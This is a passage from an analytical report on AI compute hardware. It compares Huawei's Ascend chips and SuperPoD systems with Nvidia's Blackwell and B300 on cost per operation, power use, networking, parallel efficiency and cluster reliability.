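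## What does a unit of computing cost to buy and to power?

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, is about six times slower than Nvidia's B300 in FP8, yet by September 2026 it cost nearly as much. Its cabinets draw about four times as much power as Nvidia's racks for the same FP8 arithmetic, but power matters much less to a developer's budget than the chip's price. Huawei's cheaper chips are far better value for pre-training than the 950DT, so the gap with Nvidia depends a lot on which Ascend a developer buys.

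### Price per operation

Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the Ascend 950DT and assumed $20,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for the B300. At these prices, the B300 provides 0.34 TFLOPS of FP4 compute per dollar, 3.4 times the 950DT's 0.10. Both chips provide 0.2 GB/s of memory bandwidth per dollar.

That calculation uses FP4 and the speeds on Huawei's roadmap. In FP8, the better format for judging training, the gap is 2.5 times at the roadmap speed and 3.1 times at the speed of the chips in Huawei's Atlas 650E server. In BF16 it is 2.9 times. So if the 950DT really cost $20,000, its low price would make up for about half of its lower speed.

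The 950DT now costs much more. Reuters reported on 10 September that Huawei had raised the chip's indicated price above 250,000 yuan ($37,255), 20 to 50% more than it had quoted two months earlier. *Huawei-Aktie*, an article on the German site finanzen.net that relays Bloomberg's reporting, reported a rise of about 60% in three months, to about the price of Nvidia's B200. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the final price depends on order size and extras such as networking. A 60% rise implies a price of about $23,000 in early summer, so Epoch AI's assumption was reasonable at the time.

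Prices for Huawei's other chips rose less. According to Reuters, the price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 ($11,900), and that of the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000 ($16,400). In March, BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported a planned price of 50,000 yuan for the 950PR and 70,000 for a version with faster memory.

The next table shows how many times more computing a dollar buys from a $40,000 B300 than from each Ascend chip. The 950 columns use the speeds of Huawei's slower 28-core grade.

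| B300's advantage per dollar | 950DT at $20,000 | 950DT at $37,255 | 950PR at $11,900 | 910C at $16,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 speed | 2.9 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| FP8 speed | 3.1 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 (in BF16) |
| FP4 speed | 4.3 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 7.4 (in BF16) |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

At September prices, the 950DT is the worst value of the three for arithmetic. Its buyers are paying for fast memory that pre-training only partly uses. For cheap FP8 operations, a developer would do better with the 950PR, which has the same processor and costs a third as much. The developer would need more memory bandwidth for reinforcement learning, but could buy a smaller number of 950DTs or 910Cs for that.

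The ratios are probably a little low for Huawei's chips, since Reuters gave each September price as a minimum. They also cover only the cards. A developer who buys six weak chips instead of one strong one must also buy servers, cables and switches for all six.

TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports speed figures that DeepSeek published in December from its own production clusters. Each 950DT generated text at about 30% of the speed of a Blackwell chip and processed prompts at about a third. If the two chips cost the same, DeepSeek pays roughly three times as much for hardware to get the same output. That ratio is well below the 5.8 in the table, but DeepSeek put a lot of engineering into the Ascend version, and the figures cover running a finished model, not training one.

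### Why Huawei's chips were once as good value

In 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that Huawei's Ascend 910B and Nvidia's H100 had both provided about 22 GFLOPS (thousandths of a TFLOPS) per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic. The 910B had about a third of the H100's speed and sold for 120,000 yuan, then around $16,000. The H100's original retail price was $44,000.

The tie holds only in 16-bit arithmetic and at the retail price. The 910B has no FP8 circuits, so a developer training in FP8 would have got twice as much arithmetic per dollar from the H100, even in 2022. A large buyer who paid $30,000 for an H100 would have got about 50% more 16-bit arithmetic per dollar from it than from a 910B.

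Nvidia's chips have since become much faster at roughly constant prices. Blablová and Rahman put the B200 at 64 GFLOPS per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly three times the H100's figure, and a B300 at $40,000 gives about the same. Huawei also improved with the 910C, which gives about 46 GFLOPS per dollar at September's price. But its 950DT gives only 11 GFLOPS per dollar in BF16, half of what the 910B gave four years earlier, and only 22 in FP8.

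Reuters' sources blame high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the higher prices. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, and Chinese chipmakers now buy much of their HBM on the grey market, usually for several times what buyers elsewhere pay. For the 910C, Huawei could use memory it had stockpiled before the ban, along with processor dies from TSMC. Cambricon, which has the same problem, has raised the price of its upcoming 690 chip by 20 to 30%.

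Memory may not explain the whole rise. The 60% increase, to 250,000 yuan, adds about $14,000 to the price of each chip. The 950DT in the Atlas 650E has 96 GB of memory, which would cost $1,440 at $15 per GB, a price that Epoch AI calls very conservative. At five times that price, the memory would cost $7,200, or about half of the increase. Waste in packaging might add more. But Huawei is also selling into a shortage. *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網, said in December that some recent buyers would have to wait until the second half of 2027 for delivery. Huawei is probably charging some buyers what they are willing to pay.

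If so, the price could fall when supply improves, and Huawei could sell to a favoured customer for much less without losing money. The 950DT's price is a fair guide to what an ordinary buyer would pay in late 2026, but it may be well above what the chip costs China to make.

### What complete systems cost

Public tenders are better evidence than anonymous quotes because the buyers have to publish the results. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, has bought two batches of Ascend systems for its data centre in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, says that the first batch, in April, had 6,208 chips and cost 2.06 billion yuan. The second, in August, had 3,840 chips and cost about 1.29 billion yuan before tax. Both cost around 333,000 yuan ($50,000) per chip.

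The chip was probably the 910C, though the report does not name it. The four winning bidders in August will supply 1,920, 768, 768 and 384 chips, all multiples of 384, the number of 910Cs in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. If it was the 910C, China Mobile paid about three times the card's price for each chip. The difference covers servers, optical links, switches and the suppliers' margins. The four bids ranged from about 323,000 to 370,000 yuan per chip, so the price depends somewhat on the seller and the terms.

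Nvidia systems also cost more than the bare chip, though by a smaller factor. The Next Web puts the price of an eight-chip B300 server on China's grey market at about $1 million, nearly double the US list price. That works out to about $125,000 per chip there and roughly $67,000 at list.

| System | Price per chip | GFLOPS per dollar, BF16 | GFLOPS per dollar, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile's Ascend systems, if 910C | $50,000 | 15 | 15 (in BF16) |
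| B300 server, US list price | $67,000 | 37 | 75 |
| B300 server, Chinese grey market | $125,000 | 20 | 40 |

At the US list price, the B300 gives 2.5 times as much BF16 arithmetic per dollar as the Ascend system and 5 times as much FP8. For the bare chips, the ratios were 1.4 and 2.7, so comparing only card prices understates the B300's advantage. Part of the difference arises because the China Mobile price should include the network that joins 384 chips, while a B300 server needs a further network to join it to other servers.

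Newer Chinese systems seem to cost even more. 东方财富网's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026) reports a broker's estimate that China Mobile's first batch of "new-generation" systems had a price ceiling of about 11.7 billion yuan for 20,480 chips and 448 network switches. That is about 570,000 yuan, or $85,000, per chip. China Telecom, another state operator, set a ceiling of 25.788 billion yuan including tax for a tender in November, according to 中金在线's *258亿电信超节点集采落地* (2026). Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* gives an estimate of 5,248 servers for that tender. Assuming eight chips per server, the ceiling is about 610,000 yuan per chip.

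Neither report names the chip, and several manufacturers may be supplying these systems. Winning bids can also be below the price ceiling. But if most of the chips are 950DTs, a complete Ascend system costs more per chip than a B300 server at the US list price, and provides about a seventh as much FP8 arithmetic per dollar.

### What Chinese buyers pay for Nvidia chips

American list prices do not apply to most Chinese developers, but rental rates give an idea of what they pay. *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000*, from the Shanghai price-tracking firm SMM, lists 64 servers in north-western China with Nvidia's H200 chip, released in 2024. Each server rents for 132,000 yuan a month on a five-year contract, which SMM works out as 22.92 yuan per chip per hour. Over five years, the rent comes to about 990,000 yuan ($148,000) per chip.

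Renting an H200 costs nearly the same per operation at peak speed as buying and powering one of China Mobile's Ascend 910C systems. An H200 does 1.98 PFLOPS in FP8 and rents for 198,000 yuan a year, or 100,000 yuan per PFLOPS. A 910C system costs 333,000 yuan, or about 67,000 yuan a year if the buyer spreads the price over five years. The 910C does 0.75 PFLOPS, so this is 89,000 yuan per PFLOPS, or about 97,000 with the 8,000 or so for electricity.

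The comparison favors the Ascend because the H200 rent includes the owner's profit, and probably some of the cost of the building, while the 910C figure includes neither. But a developer who trains in BF16 would get only half as much computing from the H200, which would then cost about twice as much per operation as the 910C. If many more H200s reached China, rents would probably fall and the Ascend would look expensive again. BNN Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration approved sales only with conditions that could limit how many are sold.

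At peak speeds, Ascend hardware costs around 5 times as much per unit of computing as the B300 servers a Gulf developer would give up, and about the same as the H200s a Chinese developer would otherwise rent. Lower utilisation on Ascend would raise both ratios.

### Power per operation

The best-documented comparison of power use is between Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips optically across 16 racks, and Nvidia's NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system delivers about 300 PFLOPS in BF16, compared with 180 for the NVL72. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Huawei's system draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, using the same firm's research, gave 559 kilowatts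 against 145, or 3.9 times. Since Huawei's system does 1.7 times as much arithmetic, it uses 2.3 to 2.5 times as much energy per operation.

Most of the difference in power per operation comes from the chips. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, but the 910C does fewer operations per second, so it uses about 2.1 times as much power per operation. Huawei's older manufacturing process needs more energy for each calculation. The rest of the difference probably comes from the network. The CloudMatrix has 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back, while the NVL72 connects its chips with copper cables.

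The comparison is less favourable to Huawei in FP8, and its newer chips haven't helped much. Huawei lists a cabinet of 64 950DT chips, the building block of its Atlas 950 system, at 31.1 PFLOPS in BF16 and 58.8 in FP8, with a power draw of about 100 kilowatts. The cabinet's chips are about 14% faster than those in the air-cooled Atlas 650E, which has eight chips and draws up to 14.5 kilowatts.

| Watts needed per unit | BF16, per TFLOPS | FP8, per TFLOPS | Memory bandwidth, per TB/s |
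|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 1.9 | 1.9 (in BF16) | 455 |
| Atlas 950 cabinet (950DT) | 3.2 | 1.7 | 391 |
| Atlas 650E server (950DT) | 4.3 | 2.3 | 453 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 252 |

If FP8 runs twice as fast as BF16 on the NVL72, as its FP8 figure assumes, the Atlas 950 cabinet needs 4.2 times as much power as the NVL72 for the same FP8 arithmetic, and the CloudMatrix needs 4.6 times as much. In BF16, the Atlas 950 needs much more power than the CloudMatrix for the same arithmetic, because the 950DT is slower than the 910C in that format and draws about as much power. For the same memory bandwidth, the gap in power with the NVL72 is only about 1.6 times.

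These figures are approximate. Huawei's are ratings for a full cabinet or a server at its maximum, which makes Huawei look worse because real use is usually lower. The NVL72's 145 kilowatts includes its share of networking and storage, while the Atlas 950 cabinet's 100 kilowatts probably leaves out the switches that connect it to other cabinets, which makes Huawei look better.

The 950PR is harder to compare because Huawei has published less about its systems. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reports that the Atlas 350 card, which uses the 950PR, draws 600 watts. The card delivers 0.80 PFLOPS in FP8, so it alone draws 0.75 watts per TFLOPS. Blablová and Rahman list the B300 at 1,200 watts, or 0.24 watts per TFLOPS, so the 950PR card needs about three times as much power per FP8 operation.

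Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, will widen the gap again. Epoch AI quotes Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. That figure probably refers to running models, since Rubin is only 3.5 times as fast as the B300 in FP8. Rubin is not expected to draw less power than the B300, so its FP8 performance per watt should be at most 3.5 times as high. The Atlas 950 would then need at most about 15 times as much power as a Rubin system for the same work.

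### The electricity bill

This extra power costs little. Tom's Hardware reported that electricity in mainland China cost an average of $90.70 per megawatt-hour in 2022, and that prices in some regions had fallen to $56 by 2025. American industrial customers pay very roughly $90 on average, although large data centres often negotiate their own rates.

The next table compares a 950DT in an Atlas 950 cabinet with a Blackwell chip in an NVL72. In both cases, the chip runs at full power all year, cooling and other data centre losses add 20% to its power use, and the buyer spreads its price over five years. The Blackwell chip costs $40,000 and does 5 PFLOPS in FP8.

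| Per chip, per year | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $7,450 | $8,000 |
| Electricity used | 16.4 MWh | 21.2 MWh |
| Bill at $56 per MWh | $920 | $1,190 |
| Bill at $90 per MWh | $1,480 | $1,900 |
| **Per PFLOPS in FP8, per year** | | |
| Depreciation | $8,110 | $1,600 |
| Bill at $56 per MWh | $1,000 | $240 |
| Bill at $90 per MWh | $1,610 | $380 |

Electricity for the 950DT costs 12% as much as the chip's depreciation at Chinese electricity prices and 20% at American ones. Including it barely changes the comparison between the chips. The 950DT costs 5.1 times as much per PFLOPS as the Blackwell chip on depreciation alone, and 4.6 times as much with electricity if the Ascend is in China and the Blackwell is in the United States. The ratio falls because the chips differ less in power use than in price and because Chinese electricity is cheaper. Electricity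 would be a smaller share of the total if the purchase price included servers and networks or if the chips were replaced after three years.

Electricity adds proportionally more to the cost of cheap chips. A 950PR depreciates by only about $2,400 a year. If the rest of the server doubles the card's 600 watts, electricity costs about $700 a year at the Chinese price and $1,100 at the American one, or 30 to 48% of depreciation. Even so, a 950PR in China would cost only about twice as much per PFLOPS as a Blackwell in the United States.

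The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut power bills by up to half, but only for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Technology companies had complained that those chips used more electricity. Halving the bill in the table would save $460 a year for each 950DT, about 5% of the combined cost of the chip and its power. For the 950PR, the saving would be about 11%. The subsidy therefore helps buyers modestly, and its main effect may be to remove one of their objections to switching to Chinese chips.

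### Power as a limit on construction

A developer also has to get enough power to the site. Matching the peak FP8 speed of 100,000 Blackwell chips would take about 544,000 Ascend 950DTs. With cooling, the Blackwells would need around 240 megawatts and the Ascends just over a gigawatt, which is the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Besides electricity, the chips need a building, transformers and cooling, which cost roughly $10 million per megawatt in an American data centre. Spread over 15 years, this adds about $1,000 a year for each 950DT, slightly more than its electricity at the Chinese price. Chinese construction is probably cheaper, but even at the American figure, the building and electricity together come to about a quarter of the chip's depreciation.

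The time needed to build the power supply could matter more than the money, but China seems well placed. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of silicon but has plenty of power. They note that since 2011 it has added generating capacity equal to the US grid, so a Chinese company has little reason to avoid designs that use a lot of power.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a gigawatt-scale site in Inner Mongolia, according to 华侨网's *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The chips would cost around $6 billion at September's price and need about 300 megawatts with cooling. At $56 per megawatt-hour, their electricity would cost about $150 million a year. Bloomberg's sources said installation depends on chip supply and could take more than a year. The same article says that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, has built a data centre for domestic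 chips with a planned capacity of about a gigawatt, and is already using part of it to train its GLM models.

The state operators are also building at this scale. China Telecom's chairman said on 4 December that the company has 16 campuses of around 100 megawatts each and plans gigawatt ones, according to IT之家's *中国电信柯瑞文：坚持“国芯训国模”，将适度超前算力建设* (2026). China Mobile will spend 100 billion yuan on computing in 2027 and invest in seven gigawatt-scale data centres, according to a November headline in Caixin. Many of these sites are still only planned, and a gigawatt site can take years to connect.

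Power could be a harder limit outside China. A developer in Malaysia or Europe who wanted to train on Ascends to avoid location checks would need about four times the grid capacity that Blackwell chips need for the same peak FP8 speed. Where new data centres already wait years for a grid connection, that could rule out a large run even if the developer could afford the chips.

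## Can many weak chips replace a few strong ones?

A developer needs about six Ascend 950DTs to match the peak FP8 speed of one Nvidia B300, and all six have to exchange results throughout the run. The time lost to these exchanges depends mostly on the network between the chips, which is where Huawei competes best with Nvidia. The loss is probably modest in groups of up to a few hundred chips. For thousands of chips, the best evidence is Huawei's own simulations. Huawei also has a design for connecting a million processors, but it has not built such a system.

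### How developers split a training job

Developers have several ways to split the model and the text among chips, and they usually combine them.

The simplest way to divide training among many chips is to split the data. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. At the end of each cycle, the groups average the adjustments they have calculated, which keeps the copies identical. This requires exchanging a lot of numbers, but only once per cycle.

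The developer can also split the model by layer. One group of chips might hold the first ten layers and pass its intermediate results to a second group that holds the next ten. This creates little traffic, but the later groups sit idle until the first results reach them, and the earlier ones run out of work before the end.

Splitting within a layer, called tensor parallelism, is much more demanding. Each chip holds a slice of every grid of parameters and calculates part of every result. The group must add these parts together before any chip can start the next step, so the chips exchange data several times per layer. Developers who train on long texts often split the text by position too, and each chip then needs intermediate results from chips that hold other parts of the text.

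Many recent models are also "mixtures of experts". Their layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model sends each word to only a few of them. If the experts are on different chips, every chip sends small packets to many others and waits for the results.

*UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network design for Ascend clusters. In it, Huawei's engineers calculate the traffic shares for an in-house mixture-of-experts model that apparently has two trillion parameters.

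| Split | What the chips exchange | How often | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a layer | Partial results | Several times per layer | 52.9% |
| By position in the text | Intermediate results for other positions | In each layer | 44.1% |
| By expert | Words sent to experts, and the answers | In each layer with experts | 1.5% |
| By data | Adjustments to the parameters | Once per cycle | 1.3% |
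| By layer | Intermediate results for the next group | Once per handover | 0.1% |

The first two rows account for 97% of the traffic, though the shares differ somewhat for other models. The first row usually involves only 8 to 64 neighbouring chips, so a developer can put the chips that share a layer close together on the fastest links and use slower, longer links for averaging between copies. Nvidia and Huawei both design their networks around this pattern.

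### Why extra chips spend more time waiting

Parallel efficiency is the speed of a group of chips divided by the speed it would have if no chip had to wait. For example, if eight B300s share the work of some layers, and each cycle takes 90 milliseconds of arithmetic and 10 milliseconds of communication (invented numbers), their parallel efficiency is 90%.

To add up partial results with a total size of D, each of p chips has to send about 2D × (p − 1)/p. That is 1.75D for 8 chips and 1.97D for 64, so the amount each chip sends barely changes as the group grows, while its share of the arithmetic shrinks.

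| Chips | Arithmetic (ms) | Communication (ms) | Total (ms) | Parallel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 16 | 45 | 10.7 | 55.7 | 81% |
| 32 | 22.5 | 11.1 | 33.6 | 67% |
| 64 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 | 50% |
| 128 | 5.6 | 11.3 | 17.0 | 33% |

With 16 times as many chips, the work finishes only 5.9 times as fast. Developers usually avoid this loss by using the extra chips to hold more copies of the model, so the number of chips per copy stays the same and only the averaging across copies grows. This works until larger batches stop improving the model much. After that, the only way to go faster is to split each copy across more chips.

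Weaker chips do better than the table might suggest, because their arithmetic takes longer, so communication is a smaller share of the total time. Eight B300s have about the same FP8 speed as fifty 950DTs, so either group would spend 90 milliseconds on arithmetic. Each 950DT would send 12% more data than a B300, but over a link that is 11% faster on paper, so communication would still take 10 milliseconds and efficiency would stay at 90%.

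The older 910C does worse because its links are slower, at 0.4 TB/s in each direction against the B300's 0.9. About 53 of them would match the eight B300s' peak arithmetic speed, but communication would take 25 milliseconds and efficiency would fall to 78%. The developer would need 64 chips, 20% more, to finish in the same 100 milliseconds.

So a weak chip can be efficient, but only if its links are about as fast as a strong chip's. The developer then has to buy and power six times as many links.

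The example also leaves out two kinds of delay. *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (Liao, 2026) describes the time for each step of a parallel program as the slowest processor's time plus the time to move data and synchronise. With more chips, one is more likely to be running late. And however little data a chip sends, the signal takes a few microseconds to arrive, which matters more when the developer has split the work into smaller pieces. Xu put the delay between chips in different cabinets of Huawei's newest system at 2.1 microseconds, compared with about 3 for the best existing technology.

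### Nvidia's rack and Huawei's SuperPoDs

Huawei's scale-up domains, the groups of chips joined by the fastest links, are far larger than Nvidia's. The speeds below come from Epoch AI and count one direction only, so most are about half the link speeds given earlier. Epoch AI's figure for Rubin is based on an advertised 3.6 TB/s for both directions combined, while the earlier table gives 3.0 TB/s.

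| System | Chips in the domain | Sending speed per chip (TB/s) | Can all chips send at full speed at once? | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | Yes | On sale |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | Yes | Second half of 2026 |
| CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 384 | 0.4 | Yes | On sale |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD (950DT) | up to 8,192 | 1.0 | No | Late 2026 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | up to 15,488 in the 2025 plan | 1.1 | No | 2027 |

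In Nvidia's rack, switches connect all 72 chips, and every chip can send data at 900 GB/s at the same time. Between racks, the speed drops to 100 GB/s per chip. Nvidia accepts this ninefold drop and relies on software to keep the heavy traffic inside the rack. Its chips are fast enough for 72 of them to do a lot of work before they need to communicate with another rack.

Matching one Blackwell rack in FP8 takes about 450 of Huawei's 950DTs. Huawei first tried to make up for weaker chips with the CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025 and also sold as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. It has 12 racks of 32 chips each and four racks of switches. Patel and colleagues called it arguably a generation ahead of Nvidia's and AMD's systems in how it connects chips. Nvidia had announced a similar optical system with 256 chips in 2022, but never produced it because the optical parts made it too expensive, power-hungry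 and unreliable. Huawei accepted these drawbacks because it had no stronger chip.

The CloudMatrix is the only Huawei SuperPoD that customers have used at scale for long enough to judge. Xu counted more than 300 installed systems in September 2025. There were over 750 by July 2026, according to TMTPost's *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026), and more than 1,000 by September, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

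Huawei's successor system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, would fill 160 cabinets in its full configuration, 32 of them only for communications, and take up about 1,000 square metres. Xu said that it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next rack. It would need 114 times as many chips to reach that.

The full 8,192-chip system may not exist yet. The first real machine, which Huawei showed in July, had 1,024 cards. In the UB-Mesh design, 1,024 chips fill one 16-rack "pod", and a further layer of switches joins eight pods into the full system. The July machine may therefore not have included that layer, which is the hardest part of the network to build. Tom's Hardware reported in September that Huawei described Atlas 950 systems as already in large-scale commercial use, but it could not tell which systems Huawei meant. On the same day, Xu told journalists that the 950DT, the training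 version, was still being tested and that large-scale supply would begin around the end of the year.

Huawei may also have scaled back its next system, the Atlas 960 SuperPoD. In 2025 it planned to connect 15,488 chips. At the September 2026 launch, it said the system would connect up to 4,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post. If that is the new maximum, Huawei has cut the number of connected chips by about three quarters, perhaps because it needs fewer when each is faster or because the larger network was not worth building.

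A SuperCluster links many SuperPoDs. In September, Huawei said that a SuperCluster of 256,000 cards was "currently being deployed and tested" (press release distributed by Media OutReach Newswire, 2026). If these are 950DTs, the cluster's peak FP8 speed would equal that of 41,000 to 51,000 B300s. Huawei did not give the cluster's location, the number of cards already running or any measurements from a training run.

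Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, gave two reasons for the cluster's size. He expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, and a cluster this big has enough memory for such models. It is also about the largest cluster that a single Chinese data centre campus can comfortably power.

### What 1 TB/s does and doesn't guarantee

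In a non-blocking network, every chip can send at full speed at the same time, whichever chips it is sending to. Nvidia's rack and the CloudMatrix 384 both have one. Such a network needs a lot of switch capacity, and its cost grows quickly with the number of chips. The Atlas 950 uses a layered network because, Epoch AI thinks, Huawei can't build a non-blocking one for thousands of chips. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be narrow or congested.

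The 950DT's 1 TB/s is therefore the total rate at which a chip can send data into the network. In the UB-Mesh design, each chip has 72 lanes. Inside a rack of 64, it connects directly to the seven other chips on its board and to one chip on each of the seven other boards. By default, 16 lanes lead out of the rack, which leaves at most 56 for the 14 direct neighbours, or four each. If 72 lanes carry 1 TB/s, the four lanes between two neighbours carry about 55 GB/s. Two Blackwell chips in the same rack can exchange data at up to 900 GB/s.

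Huawei's routing software narrows this gap by sending data along several paths at once, including indirect ones. But when all the chips are busy, an indirect path used by one pair of chips is unavailable to another. The product may also divide its lanes differently from the design.

Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the two figures that would settle how good the network is: pairwise bandwidth (the speed between two given chips) and bisection bandwidth (the speed at which one half of the system can send data to the other half). A non-blocking network of 8,192 chips at 1 TB/s each would have a bisection bandwidth of about 4.1 PB/s (petabytes, or thousands of terabytes, a second). The 16 PB/s that Huawei advertises for the SuperPoD is the number of chips multiplied by 2 TB/s, counting both directions, so it does not show whether there are bottlenecks between the chips.

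In September, Huawei's Xu said that the company's interconnect carries up to 800 GB/s between racks, compared with 200 GB/s for Nvidia, according to Live Science's *Huawei unveils 'SuperCluster' architecture*. His figure for Nvidia is twice Epoch AI's, so he was probably counting both directions. On that basis, a 950DT's connection would be at least 60% slower between racks than within one, while a Blackwell chip's is almost 90% slower. By default, UB-Mesh uses only 16 of 72 lanes, or 22%, between racks.

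Huawei therefore has an advantage between racks, and a developer with weak chips needs it. A layer that eight B300s can share inside one Nvidia rack would need 50 of the 950DTs, which still fit in one Huawei rack. But a job that needs a whole Nvidia rack would spread over about seven Huawei racks.

In Huawei simulations of a system of about 8,000 chips, Liao and colleagues found that training with a mesh inside each rack ran at 93 to 96% of the speed it reached with a non-blocking network. The full layered design cut the network's share of the system's cost from 67% to 20%. The results come from Huawei's in-house simulator, which its engineers had calibrated against prototype hardware, and nobody outside Huawei seems to have checked them. They assume that software places each part of the job well. Epoch AI's main concern is that if it doesn't, data will keep crossing the shared links and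 congestion will waste much of the computing power.

Mixtures of experts may suit these systems particularly well. A developer can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip stores and runs fewer of them. According to Huawei, 96% of the resulting messages between chips are two bytes long. Communication speed then depends more on how many messages a chip can handle per second than on the bandwidth of its links.

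Google already connects 9,216 of its Ironwood chips into one system in which communication speed also depends on where each chip sits, though the layout is different. This suggests that a large network with uneven speeds can work for AI, but Google's chips are much stronger than Huawei's, and Google has spent a decade writing software for them.

### Failures and restarts

In a large training run, all the chips depend on each other, so one broken part can stop the whole job. Developers therefore regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. After a failure, they replace or bypass the broken part, reload the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since.

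Clusters with more parts have more failures. If each of 100,000 links in a cluster fails once every five years, a link fails every 26 minutes on average. Optical links are the main worry because they fail more often than copper cables, and a system that spans many racks needs a lot of them.

Liao and colleagues estimated network failures for a cluster of about 8,000 chips. There would be one every 13.8 hours with a conventional non-blocking network and one every 98.5 hours with UB-Mesh, which uses copper for about 94% of its cables. Huawei's repairs took 75 minutes on average, so the cluster would be available 91.6% of the time with the conventional network and 98.8% with UB-Mesh. Better monitoring, which finds a fault in 10 minutes and moves the work elsewhere in another 3, would raise availability with UB-Mesh to 99.78%.

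Larger clusters fail more often. A cluster of 256,000 chips is about 31 times as large, so even the UB-Mesh network would fail about every 3.2 hours. If each failure stops the whole job for 13 minutes and the developer saves a checkpoint every half hour, the cluster repeats 15 minutes of work per failure on average. It then loses 28 minutes out of every 202, or 14%. A cluster of 41,000 B300s has the same peak FP8 speed and would lose only 2.3% if its network failed equally often per chip. The larger number of chips alone would make the Ascend run take about 13% longer.

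The true loss could be smaller, because the network can route data around some broken links without stopping the job. Each UB-Mesh rack also has a spare 65th chip that takes over when one of the others fails. The spares add under 2% to the number of chips. Xu said that Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable and that they switch away from a fault within about 100 nanoseconds, too fast for the software to detect.

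It could also be larger. The estimates leave out failures of the chips and their memory, and the extra network that joins the SuperPoDs. The UB-Mesh design uses copper between neighbouring racks, but the Atlas 950 connects all its cabinets optically, so its failure rate may be higher than estimated unless Xu's claim about optics holds. Epoch AI adds that Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip Blackwell racks, and a pod with a hundred times as many chips will be harder to assemble.

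### One million processors as one computer

Huawei said in September that its overall design, Peerium, can make a million processors work as one computer. In this design, software divides a job into groups within groups, so that most synchronising happens among nearby chips. Any processor can read memory elsewhere in the system using a single set of addresses, and processors exchange data directly, without a central processor controlling the exchange.

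UnifiedBus makes this possible by connecting AI chips, ordinary processors, memory and storage with a single protocol. A typical Nvidia system uses one kind of connection inside a server or rack and others beyond it, and each change of protocol delays the data. Huawei has published the UnifiedBus specification so that other companies can use it.

Epoch AI doubted an earlier version of the claim in an analysis published before the Peerium announcement. It wrote that a single protocol does not make all connections equal. Huawei's systems still use different links and switches at different distances, and its current ones keep separate networks for some kinds of traffic. A common set of addresses lets a program reach distant memory easily, but the slowest link on the way still limits how fast the data arrives.

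Liao acknowledges that speed falls and delay grows with distance, and that performance suffers when the software groups chips differently from the hardware. He argues that training already suits this kind of machine because the most frequent exchanges involve the fewest chips. "One computer" is best understood as a claim about how programmers address and organise the machine, not a promise that a million chips will run a million times as fast as one.

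The largest published test of how well the design scales is a simulation by Liao and colleagues, in which per-chip performance on two large models at 64,000 chips stayed above 95% of its level at about 1,000 chips. That is encouraging, but a system that ran at only half its peak speed at both sizes would score 100% on this measure. The simulation also stops at about a sixteenth of a million chips.

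Huawei's own performance forecast implies some loss as well. Xu forecast that a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would train 17 times as fast as a CloudMatrix 384. It has 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would train about 20% more slowly than a 910C, even though its FP8 speed is higher than the 910C's BF16 speed. The larger network may explain part of this, as may running some of the work in BF16, in which the 950DT is slower. Xu said in September that the new SuperPoDs use their computing power more efficiently in training than other clusters, but the published accounts of his remarks include no numbers.

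Chinese supercomputers are a precedent for using many weak chips. According to The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US*, China built supercomputers from large numbers of weaker processors and reached exascale (a million trillion operations a second) more than two years before the United States. Those machines used more power than their American counterparts.

To match 100,000 Blackwell chips, a developer who wanted to avoid a governance mandate would need about 544,000 Ascend 950DTs, twice as many as are in the cluster that Huawei is now testing.

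## How well do real training runs go on Chinese chips?

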